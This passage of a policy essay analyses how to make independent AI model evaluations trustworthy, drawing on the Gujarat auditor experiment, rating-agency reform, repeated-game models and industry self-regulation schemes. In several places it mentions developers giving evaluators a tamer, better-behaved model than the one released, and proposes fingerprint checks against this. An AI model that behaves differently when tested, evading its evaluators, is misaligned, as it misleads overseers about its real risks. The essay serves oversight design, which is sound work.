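| Auditors' readings of airborne particles at 75–100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
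| Colleges' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that falsely showed the plant within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59% were above it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but assigned auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit.

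In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution when a plant had not chosen them. The improvement therefore did not come from better auditors joining the scheme. This result is useful for anyone designing an approved list because it shows that an auditor's honesty can depend on who hired it.

Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average reduction also depends heavily on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were real.

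The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions in pollution, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The way the regulator enforced the limits explains this fairly well. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

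Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system got all four. They have some weaker evidence about accuracy pay, since assigned auditors' pollution readings jumped just as it began, but something else could have changed at the same time.

They also argue that the parts depend on each other. A higher fee without checks might only give a dishonest auditor more money. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some checks. Random assignment at the old price would leave auditors unable to afford the tests. An agreement that adopted only the cheapest part might therefore not get the same results.

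### Differences between a factory and an AI model

Much of the experiment depended on an agreed way of measuring pollution. A college could sample the same outlet with the same equipment as the auditor, so a large and repeated gap between their readings was good evidence of a false report. By contrast, two evaluators who disagree about whether a model would deceive its users may simply have used different prompts.

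Paying for accuracy is hard to copy for the same reason. An evaluator rewarded for agreeing with a second evaluator would avoid unusual methods, which sometimes find new problems. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which the person paying secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Examiners could do this with the planted flaws from the admission test. Bonuses for correct answers about these known flaws would not break the AI Evaluator Forum's rule against pay that depends on findings, as long as the evaluator's verdict on the developer's model did not affect them.

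The small number of developers is another problem. An auditor in Gujarat could risk annoying one textile plant because there were hundreds of others. With six developers and three evaluators for each risk, every evaluator would expect to work with every developer again within a few years. An assigned evaluator could not hope to win more work by being lenient, but might still want a friendly reception next time, or a job with the developer.

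AI developers also control more of what an evaluator sees than the plants in Gujarat did. Auditors there booked their visits in advance, so a plant could turn on its filters for the day. An AI developer could provide a version of the model that behaves better than the one it plans to release, and the evaluator might have no way to notice.

The auditors in Gujarat often invented numbers. Nothing similar has come to light about the main AI evaluators, so assignment would probably improve their reports by much less than 80%. The regulator in Gujarat could also punish plants, and about one in ten had its electricity or water cut off in the year before the study, whereas an accurate report on an AI model may have no consequences.

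Despite these differences, the experiment is strong evidence against relying on a list alone. Gujarat required auditors to be qualified, regularly recertified and rotated, and could remove them, but they still filed false reports on a large scale when the plants chose and paid them.

### A clearinghouse for AI audits

In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists made the most direct proposal for assigning AI evaluators. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, is a four-part proposal for the US government to create an intermediary between developers and auditors.

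1. A federal clearinghouse would oversee the firms that audit AI.
2. It would accredit auditors against clear minimum standards.
3. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the accredited auditors, including new ones.
4. The clearinghouse would act as a neutral intermediary and assign auditors to audits.

Garcia and Siegel Singh considered having a government agency do the testing, but they think recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies less independent and more exposed to party politics. They want Congress to have agencies oversee private auditors instead. Their model resembles American financial auditing, in which auditors answer to a separate oversight board, except that companies choose their own financial auditors.

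The clearinghouse would prevent developers from picking the mildest auditor, and because it would arrange every official audit, it would know if a report went missing. If fees went into a common fund, an auditor's income would also not depend on any one developer's goodwill. If a developer paid its assigned auditor directly, the developer could still pay late or dispute the bill after an unwelcome report.

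Opt-in fees are the weakest part of the plan. Developers that opt in are likely to be those with the least to hide, and any of them could leave after a bad audit and withdraw its funding. A private agreement would have the same problem, but it could reduce the risk of developers leaving by requiring them to pay fees three years in advance and forfeit them if they left.

An assigning office could also favour some evaluators over others. Drawing names by lot limits this, but somebody still has to decide who goes into the draw. The office should publish the names in each draw, the reason for leaving anyone out, and the result. A developer should be able to hire other evaluators for extra work or a second opinion, but only the assigned evaluator's report should count towards the agreement.

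### Where the money could come from

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money". Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The main candidates for funding them are insurers, governments, charitable donors and a levy on developers.

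A levy would be affordable. In the earlier example, six developers needed 96 evaluations a year. If each evaluation cost $300,000 to $600,000, as does the lowest level of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, the total would be $29 million to $58 million a year. Each developer would owe about $5 million to $10 million, which is at most 0.2% of a company's revenue if it takes in $5 billion a year.

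The levy should not depend on how many models a developer submits, because a charge per model would give the developer a reason to describe a new model as a minor update. A yearly payment based on revenue avoids this and costs small developers less. But the largest developer might then supply half the money, and if it threatened to leave, every evaluator would worry. Capping any one company's share at perhaps a quarter of the fund would help.

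Insurers have a better reason than developers to want evaluators to find problems, since they pay when something goes wrong. Koivula and Tlaie trace Germany's TÜV inspection organisations to an association that more than 20 businessmen formed to inspect and insure boilers after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reported that Miles Brundage expects insurers to demand audits before they cover AI developers or businesses that rely heavily on AI.

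However, an insurer has a financial reason to test for a harm only if its policy covers that harm. Some insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on these requests quickly. An insurer that excludes catastrophes has no financial reason to pay for tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons. Even one that covers them can lose no more than its policy limit, however many people are hurt. Insurers also compete for clients and might attract a developer by accepting a lenient evaluator. They could help pay for tests of ordinary failures, such as a business losing data, but tests for the worst risks need other funding.

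Publicly funded evaluators would not depend on developers for money, but politicians could still influence them. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the annual budget of CAISI, the American government's testing centre, at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, and critics feared that the centre might soften its findings to please the technology industry.

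Closeness to the president may bring the centre more money and attention, as supporters of the change think, but it would not reassure a reader who wants to know whether a published finding is complete. Public money works better if a legislature grants it for several years at a time and an independent office passes it to evaluators. The British institute's budget of roughly $80 million would more than cover all 96 evaluations in the example.

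Donors already support some evaluators and researchers, but their money can be comparatively small and uncertain. By its launch, AVERI, the institute Brundage founded to promote audits of frontier AI, had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14. Some of its donors work at leading AI companies. They may well want more scrutiny of their employers, as Brundage says, but an evaluator that took such gifts would have to disclose them. Donors can also lose interest after a few years, whereas developers will need evaluators for as long as they release models.

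A levy on developers is the best main source of funding for an industry agreement because it raises enough money and does not depend on Congress or the next grant. Donors or governments could pay for work that developers have little reason to fund, such as repeating a sample of evaluations. Developers as a group would still be paying for their own evaluation, so the levy keeps an evaluator's income from depending on its reports only if developers cannot cut the budget when they dislike the findings.

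### Objections to assigned evaluators

Developers could reasonably object that an outsider will match them poorly with evaluators, whose skills vary much more than those of the environmental auditors in Gujarat. The office should therefore draw names only from evaluators approved for the risk in question, as the model duty requires, and take languages and special tools into account. It should also consider each evaluator's capacity, as Duflo and colleagues did when they assigned plants to audit firms in proportion to each firm's number of certified teams.

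A right to reject evaluators would help with mismatches but would also bring back some of the shopping. In the example of the three cyber evaluators, suppose a developer could reject one without giving a reason. It would reject the evaluator that finds 95% of flaws, and its chance of a clean report would rise from 15% to 20%. If all six developers did the same, the best evaluator on the list would never be assigned. A developer should have to show a conflict of interest or a missing skill, and the office should publish how often it accepts such claims.

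Security is a more serious concern. A developer that chooses its own evaluator can check the evaluator's staff and computers first, and may have worked with the same people for years. If the office drew a new evaluator for each release, more outsiders would learn each developer's secrets, and a leak would be harder to trace.

The agreement can reduce this risk by having developers vet everyone in the pool at the start of the year, before they know who will examine them. They would have to raise any security objections then, with evidence, and could not invent one after being assigned a strict evaluator. Some of the risk would remain even if evaluators worked on the developer's premises. For the most sensitive material, a developer could ask the office to draw only from evaluators with government security clearance.

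Developers would also worry about delay. The draw takes minutes, but a new evaluator has to sign contracts, learn the developer's systems and find out whom to ask for what. If this takes four weeks, a developer that gets a new evaluator for each of its four releases a year would spend 16 weeks a year on this process, and some releases would have to wait.

Longer terms solve much of this problem. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where getting to know a client is expensive, as it is in financial auditing. An AI evaluator could serve the same developer for three years and spend four weeks settling in once instead of twelve times. It could also compare each model with the last. The office should name a reserve evaluator for every risk in case the main evaluator is busy, and the developer should give notice of a release well in advance.

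A long term brings the evaluator closer to the people it examines. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. But in their own study, the same audit firms became more truthful when the incentives changed. The term should therefore be fixed and non-renewable, and the developer should not be able to end it early. When the term ends, the office should draw a different evaluator by lot. Gujarat's three-year limit did not keep auditors honest, presumably in part because a plant could choose another lenient auditor when the old one left.

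If every term ended in the same year, all the developers would have to train new evaluators at once. Replacing a third of the evaluators each year would be better. If a risk had only three evaluators and each served in turn, a developer would have the first one again after nine years at the latest, so rotation would provide less protection than it would with a longer list.

Assigning evaluators also does not make a developer's staff cooperate with them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, two of whom believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, CNBC reported. Whatever the reason for those firings, employees who fear for their jobs will tell an assigned evaluator as little as they would tell one the company chose. The agreement's rules on access and retaliation would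 have to apply in both cases.

### The American attempt to assign rating agencies

The US Congress has tried to move an industry away from choosing its own examiners. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave their highest grade to many complex mortgage-based investments that later lost much of their value. The banks selling these investments had chosen and paid the agencies. In 2010, Senator Al Franken proposed that a board at the SEC, the American securities regulator, randomly assign an agency to each new investment of this kind, according to HousingWire.

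Congress passed a weaker version that year as part of the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the crisis. The SEC first had to study the conflicts of interest and whether assignment was feasible. It then had to set up an assignment system unless it decided that "an alternative system would better serve the public interest", as summarised in Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*.

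The SEC asked for public comments in May 2011. Over the following months its staff met with Moody's, Fitch, smaller agencies and Franken, as the SEC's *Comments on Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study* records. The financial industry opposed Franken's plan, according to GlobalCapital's *Industry Gears Up Opposition To Franken Amendment*. Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for stricter financial rules, asked the SEC in September 2011 to explore "more sweeping reforms".

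In December 2012 the SEC's staff published the study, *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings*. Its title page stated that the Commission itself had expressed no view. According to the law firm Orrick, the staff considered three options: assigning agencies, strengthening an existing programme that encouraged unsolicited ratings, and tying agencies' pay to accuracy. They did not choose one, and recommended a public discussion among supporters and critics. The discussion took place in May 2013, and the SEC never introduced the assignment system.

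The wording of the law probably contributed a great deal to this outcome. Franken wanted to require a new system, but Congress required only a study and left the SEC to judge the alternatives. Each further meeting was a reasonable next step, and companies kept choosing their rating agencies in the meantime. The agencies and their clients had strong reasons to keep objecting, while the investors who might have benefited each had less at stake. The SEC also faced less pressure to act as memories of the crisis faded.

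AI developers might resist assignment for similar reasons, and under a voluntary agreement each of them would have to consent. The evaluators may be easier to persuade than Moody's was. Many are non-profits with more requests than they can handle, and an assigned pool would offer them steady funding and better access. Developers also don't yet have decades of business built around the present arrangement, though OpenAI's contracts with its four embedded evaluators show that such business is starting to form.

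The agreement should not leave assignment for later study. It could set a date from which evaluators will be drawn by lot within each speciality, unless the members adopt a better method first. Assignment would then begin even if the members failed to agree, whereas at the SEC a failure to agree left the old system in place.

If developers refused to have evaluators assigned to them, a weaker substitute could be modelled on the programme for unordered ratings. Whenever a developer gave its chosen evaluator access to a model, a second listed evaluator could ask for the same access and publish its own report. A lenient evaluator would then risk embarrassment. But someone would have to pay the second evaluator, and each extra team would increase the risk of a leak.

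Developers could also start by accepting assigned evaluators for a third of their evaluations, or 32 of the 96 in the example. The body that keeps the list could then compare the reports each evaluator wrote when a developer chose it with those it wrote when it was assigned, as Duflo and colleagues did with audit firms. With 12 evaluators, each would write fewer than three assigned reports a year, so it would take several years to detect anything but a large difference.

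## Why developers would join, stay or leave

Developers can decline to sign a voluntary agreement, or leave it later. A developer that signs gives up several weeks per release, some secrecy and perhaps the choice of who examines it. In return, it gets reports that outsiders have more reason to believe, and its rivals promise to make the same concessions, though that promise is worth little if they can secretly do less.

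### When keeping the promise pays

Economists model this problem as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice many times and can react to what the others did before. Suppose that every three months, each developer either complies with the agreement or secretly evades it, for example by giving its evaluator a tamer model than the one it will release. Five numbers describe a developer's position:

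- *R* is what it earns per period when everyone complies.
- *T* is what it earns in a period when it evades and the others comply.
- *P* is what it earns per period after the agreement has collapsed.
- *q* is the chance, in each period, that somebody discovers an evasion.
- *δ* (delta) is the weight it puts on the next period. If δ is 0.8, earning 10 next period is worth as much to it as earning 8 now.

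A developer gains most from evading the agreement (*T*), less from complying with it (*R*), and least if it collapses (*P*). In the model, the agreement collapses permanently once somebody discovers an evasion.

A developer that evades once gains *T* − *R* immediately. With probability *q* it then loses *R* − *P* in every later period. Counted at today's value, those losses are δ(R − P) + δ²(R − P) + δ³(R − P) and so on, which adds up to δ(R − P)/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good as evading if the expected loss is no smaller than the gain:

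qδ(R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives the usual form of the condition:

δq(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R).

The same condition applies to a developer that plans to evade in every period until it is caught. If evading once doesn't benefit the developer, neither does evading again under the same conditions.

With R = 10, T = 14 and P = 6, the gain from evading and the loss per period after a collapse are both 4, so they cancel out and the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). This means δ must be at least 0.5 if evasion is always discovered (q = 1), and at least 0.8 if it is discovered only a quarter of the time (q = 0.25). The table shows how this minimum changes when the gain from evading is larger or the loss after a collapse is smaller.

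| Payoffs | Evasion always discovered | Discovered half the time | Discovered a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 10, T = 14, P = 6 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Evading pays more (T = 20) | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Collapse hurts less (P = 9) | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

A race to build more capable models makes the condition harder to meet. It raises *T*, because a lead of a few weeks may win customers or let a company use its new model to build the next one. It also lowers δ, because a developer cares less about the agreement's future if it thinks the race may soon be over. Suppose a developer would normally value the next period at 95% of this one, but sees a 20% chance that some company will have an unbeatable lead by then. Its δ is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. With the original payoffs, it would comply if discovery were certain, but not if the chance of discovery were one in four. A developer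 that expects to win the race also expects to lose less if the agreement collapses, as in the last row of the table.

Some breaches of the agreement are easier to detect than others. Using an unlisted evaluator is easy to spot, because a developer has to name its evaluator to get credit. It is much harder to spot a developer giving a listed evaluator a tamer model than the one it plans to release. The agreement could require developers to record a digital fingerprint of the model's files at the time of the test and again at release, so an inspector could later check whether they matched. A mismatch would not prove evasion, since developers often adjust a model after testing, but the developer would have to explain the change.

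### What the model leaves out

Meeting the condition makes lasting compliance possible but does not guarantee it. If every developer expects the others to evade, evading is each one's best response, however patient they all are. Public reports and regular meetings help partly because they give each developer a reason to expect the others to comply.

The threat of collapse may also be hard to believe, because if one of six developers cheats, the other five may prefer to continue without it. They could fine the cheat instead, but the fine would have to be large to deter cheating on its own. With δ at 0.7 and a one-in-four chance of discovery, a fine paid in the next period would have to be about 23, more than two periods' earnings, to outweigh a gain of 4 from cheating.

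The model includes no false accusations, but a real evaluator might mistake an honest error for cheating. A rule that ended the agreement after one accusation would probably end it quickly. The payoffs also include only what developers earn. All six might keep an agreement that required almost nothing of them and made the public no safer.

### A programme without penalties

The chemical industry tried an agreement with almost no penalties. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all of its roughly 180 members had to adopt.

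*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the history of Responsible Care and reports the best-known test of it. The programme had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes called for continual waste reduction, for example, but did not specify an amount. Each company assessed its own progress annually, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any by the time of the study.

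King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They gave more poisonous chemicals greater weight and compared each plant with others of similar size making similar products.

Companies that were large, well known or focused on chemicals were more likely to be members, and they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to belong. Membership may have given them cover, because outsiders could not easily tell a careful member from a careless one.

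Members did not reduce their emissions faster than other companies. In one version of the analysis, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about 2. Members also improved more slowly than similar companies. That difference was no longer statistically clear when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, partly because few companies joined or left. Members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look more polluting. The study is therefore good evidence that membership did not help much, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

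*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The study covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't.

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, by the same two researchers (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), found that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A different method put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

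The two findings can both be right. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and may kill its staff, so the company benefits directly from learning how to prevent one, whereas neighbours bear much of the harm from pollution. In the model, a company gains little or nothing by evading a rule against accidents, and shared advice may be enough. AI developers should likewise need little pressure to test for faults that annoy their own customers, and more to test for harms to other people.

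From 2005, Responsible Care required members to get certified by outside bodies, which should have made poor performance harder to hide. However, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. These results don't rule out a small benefit, but they fit the model, in which a higher chance of being caught deters a company from evasion only in proportion to what it loses if caught.

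### Nuclear operators who feared each other's accidents

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the American utilities that ran nuclear plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each plant, in addition to the government's inspections. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. The chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, told the outlet that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

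INPO can put pressure on a badly run plant. It delivers its criticism to chief executives in person, and its ratings affect what a plant pays the industry's collective insurer, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. In its first 15 years, INPO sometimes persuaded companies to shut down a plant, or to delay starting one, until they had fixed a safety problem. King and Lenox add that INPO twice showed its findings to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

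*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), which drew on more than 100 interviews, described INPO as a powerful force behind the industry's improvement after the accident. The title refers to the danger the operators shared, that a disaster at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. In the model, this danger made *P* very low. *T* was also low, because regulation limited competition between utilities. A plant that will run for decades also gives its owner a reason to care about the future.

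American law gave nuclear operators more reason to care about each other's safety. Reddy, who writes about AI liability, explains that under the Price-Anderson Act, all operators must contribute if a major accident costs more than the responsible plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, a blogger on nuclear power, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If so, operators have little choice but to join, although membership is formally voluntary.

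INPO's effect on plant safety is hard to measure because every utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC was changing its rules at the same time. Severe accidents are also so rare that decades without one are weak evidence that a particular institution prevented them. There is better evidence that INPO changed what companies did, since companies closed plants or delayed opening them at its request.

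Newcomers may not accept the arrangement. Several nuclear start-ups are balking at joining, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of the E&E article. A start-up that needs to build its first reactor before its money runs out has less reason to be patient than an old utility. A new AI developer could be in the same position.

### Factory inspections with a contract behind them

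In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Private inspectors had visited factories in the building before it fell. Within weeks of the collapse, clothing brands and two international trade union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories.

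The Accord employed a chief safety inspector who was independent of the brands and factories. Its engineers inspected all the members' factories, instead of each brand hiring its own inspectors. Each brand contributed in proportion to how much it bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year. The Accord published the inspection reports and the factories' progress with repairs, so anyone could see which factories were late.

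A factory that refused to make repairs would lose the business of every member brand. The brands also promised to make sure factories could afford the repairs, through loans, higher prices or other means. A committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives handled disputes, and either side could take its decisions to binding arbitration. In 2016 the unions used this right against two global brands they accused of failing to press their suppliers to make repairs on time. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million.

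The Accord reported that by 2018 factories had fixed more than four-fifths of the hazards found in the first inspections. These fixes were physical changes, such as new fire doors and stronger columns, so they are more direct evidence than a company's description of its own procedures. But some of them might have happened without the Accord, because the Bangladeshi government and a rival scheme were also inspecting factories, and brands would have done something after such a disaster anyway.

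| Scheme | Who checked | Who saw the results | What a laggard faced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The company itself | The trade association | Embarrassment and offers of help |
| INPO | INPO's inspectors | Chief executives and, in a few cases, the government | Higher insurance costs, and possibly a government shutdown |
| Bangladesh Accord | Shared engineers, independent of brands and factories | The public | Lost orders for factories; arbitration for brands |

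Members changed their conduct in the two schemes where a well-informed party could penalise those that lagged behind. King and Lenox suggested, based on the nuclear comparison, that self-regulation may need explicit penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". King's essay for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, similarly describes effective programmes as having impartial checks and outside pressure from campaigners or governments. Responsible Care's experience after 2005 suggests that impartial checks are not enough without outside pressure.

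Three schemes are too few to settle the matter, and they differ in other ways. The Accord is less similar to an AI agreement than it seems, because the brands that signed it mostly promised to make other companies repair their factories, while AI developers would be promising to submit to inspection themselves. A closer equivalent would be an agreement among large customers or cloud computing companies to deal only with developers that approved evaluators had examined.

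### One auditor and a joint pause

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model may hesitate to stop work if its rivals will carry on. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett proposed coordinated pausing, in which developers would stop together. In one version, several developers would share a "mutual auditor" and agree to pause if any of their models failed the auditor's tests.

A shared auditor would see every member's models, which would make evasion harder to hide. If all members had to pause when one failed a test, the developer that failed would not lose ground while it fixed the problem. But developers whose models had passed would have to stop too, and the leader would have more to lose from this than a company that was behind. A struggling developer might even welcome a joint pause.

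False alarms would also make each developer pause much more often. Suppose six developers each have four models tested a year, and the auditor wrongly fails a safe model 2% of the time. A developer that paused only for its own failures would have an 8% chance of at least one needless pause in a year (1 − 0.98⁴). If all six paused for any failure, the chance would be 38% (1 − 0.98²⁴).

Having a second evaluator from the approved list confirm each failure could reduce this problem. If the two evaluators' mistakes were independent, the yearly chance of a needless joint pause would fall to about 1%. However, if each finds 80% of real dangers, both would find only 64%. As a sensible compromise, the developer of the failing model could pause at once, and the others could pause only if the second evaluator confirms the failure and their own models are likely to have the same flaw.

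Later proposals keep the testing but mostly leave out the automatic joint pause. The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse would assign auditors without making one developer's release depend on another's result. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would certify outside auditors, though Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. The ten companies behind the Paris call agreed to give early warnings and to "formulate collective responses to emerging threats" (quoted in BetaKit). Those responses could include a joint pause, but the companies have not promised one.

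### Meta's case against a common body

Among the large American developers, Meta has been the most prominent opponent of a common body. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against an industry standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing. Zuckerberg has nonetheless called independent evaluators "industry best practice" and asked for a "larger and more diverse ecosystem" of them, as quoted in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026). Meta also agreed to hire an outside auditor when it signed the White House Accord, which has no penalties.

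Zuckerberg argues that developers don't need an agreement to behave well, because customers will avoid AI agents that ignore their instructions and a company is liable if its model causes harm. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking other developers to wait. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," he wrote (quoted in Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). Alignment here means getting a model to do what its users intend.

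In the model's terms, he is saying that a developer gains no more by evading than by complying. This is plausible for an agent that deletes a customer's files, since the customer will notice and leave. It is much less plausible for a model that follows instructions very well, including instructions from somebody who wants to build a weapon. The victims of an attack may have no dealings with the developer, may be unable to prove which model the attacker used, and may suffer losses larger than the company could pay. The Responsible Care studies show a similar split, with a possible reduction in accidents but not in pollution.

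Zuckerberg and the supporters of a common body also seem to disagree about who gets the blame after a disaster. Lenox (2004) noted in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that a whole industry often suffers when its members fail to regulate themselves. If an AI disaster led governments to restrict every developer, each would have a strong interest in how the others tested their models, as nuclear operators did. But if customers instead moved to a more careful rival, that rival would gain from the disaster and have little reason to help prevent it.

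King and Lenox found that companies focused on chemicals were more likely to join Responsible Care than diversified ones, whose reputations depended less on the industry's. This might partly explain why Meta, which earns most of its revenue from advertising, is less interested in a common body than OpenAI and Anthropic are. It can't be the whole explanation, because Google also earns most of its revenue from advertising and is helping to plan one.

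An agreement could start without Meta. The other developers would get comparable reports on one another, and customers could ask Meta why its models had none. The developers should not weaken the agreement to get Meta to sign. Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, pointed out that companies can enjoy many of an association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without joining. If a weak AI agreement persuaded governments not to regulate, Meta would benefit whether or not it had joined.

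### A pledge that one company could rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unconditional public pledge to pause development if its safeguards were not good enough for its models. The company had built much of its reputation on caution, and critics can reasonably cite the change as evidence that voluntary promises give way under competition.

However, an unconditional pledge is harder to keep than a mutual one. The model doesn't include a payoff for a developer that complies while its rivals don't. Suppose it is 3 per period, compared with 6 if nobody complies. The developer would then lose 3 in every period it complied alone, and however patient it was, it would never recover that loss unless its example eventually persuaded the others to comply. A company that gave up such a promise might still keep one that its rivals were keeping too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September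 that he wanted rivals to slow down together, and asked for permission under competition law to arrange this.

Anthropic wrote the pledge alone, so it could also change it without anyone else's consent. An industry-wide agreement should not let a member change the terms this way. A member could propose changes to the other members or leave, but leaving should require a year's notice, and the member should complete any evaluation already begun. Otherwise a developer could leave the week before an embarrassing report.

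### Developers outside the agreement

Some American executives and officials worry that safety rules would help Chinese developers overtake American ones. The effect of outside competition on an agreement depends on whose business the outsiders take. If they reduced *R*, *T* and *P* by the same amount, the condition for compliance would not change, because it depends only on the differences between them. If they took business mainly from developers waiting for test results, only *R* would fall. With *R* at 8 instead of 10, δ would have to be at least 0.75 even if evasion were always discovered, and 0.92 if it were discovered a quarter of the time.

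Members therefore have good reason to keep the waiting time short and to invite outsiders to join. A Chinese developer might be unwilling to show an unreleased model to evaluators based in Britain or the United States, especially if those evaluators also worked for their governments. The agreement could admit qualified evaluators from other countries and let the testing institute of a developer's own country observe their work. Chinese and American authorities might still forbid access to unreleased models for security reasons, in which case evaluators could test only released ones.

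Open-weight developers publish the files that make up a model so that anyone can download and run it. Nobody can recall the files once they are public, and users can remove the safeguards, so evaluation before release matters more for these models than for others. After release, however, an evaluator can test the model for as long as it likes without permission and publish what it finds. The body that keeps the approved list should fund such tests for capable models whose developers have not joined. Those developers would still face scrutiny, though too late to stop the first release.

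Dissatisfied developers might also create their own list. Something similar happened in Bangladesh, where Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead of joining the Accord. Unions were not parties to the Alliance. But the two schemes agreed on common technical standards for inspections, so a brand could not get weaker building rules by choosing one over the other.

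A second list of AI evaluators could be useful if it included good evaluators missing from the first. But it could also include evaluators that had failed the first list's tests, and most buyers would not know the difference. The organizations running the lists should therefore accept each other's evaluators only if those evaluators pass the same kind of test, with flaws planted for them to find, and should publish the pass rates. If the organization running the second list refused, buyers would have some reason to trust that list less.

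### Clauses that make joining safer and leaving harder

Under a minimum-participation clause, duties begin only when enough developers have signed, so early signatories need not fear complying alone. The clause also lets developers find out which of them are serious about an agreement, since a developer whose only concern is that its rivals won't comply has no reason to refuse.

The clause can give too much power to the last developer needed. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, could take effect only after countries responsible for 55% of the industrialised world's carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. After the United States declined to ratify, the treaty needed Russia to reach that level, and Russia did not ratify until late 2004. If an AI agreement needed all six developers in the earlier examples, any one of them could delay it for years or demand a weaker duty.

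A better rule would bring the basic duties, such as using listed evaluators and publishing their reports, into force once four of the six developers had joined. More burdensome duties, such as waiting for the results before release, could begin when a fifth joined. The agreement should survive the departure of one member, because otherwise any developer could threaten to end it by leaving.

Losing three years of prepaid fees would not by itself keep a developer in the agreement. At the levy estimated earlier, the fees would total between $15 million and $30 million, which a company with annual revenue of $5 billion takes in every one to two days. A deposit large enough to deter a developer from taking a few weeks' lead would probably have to be at least ten times larger.

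### Customers and insurers

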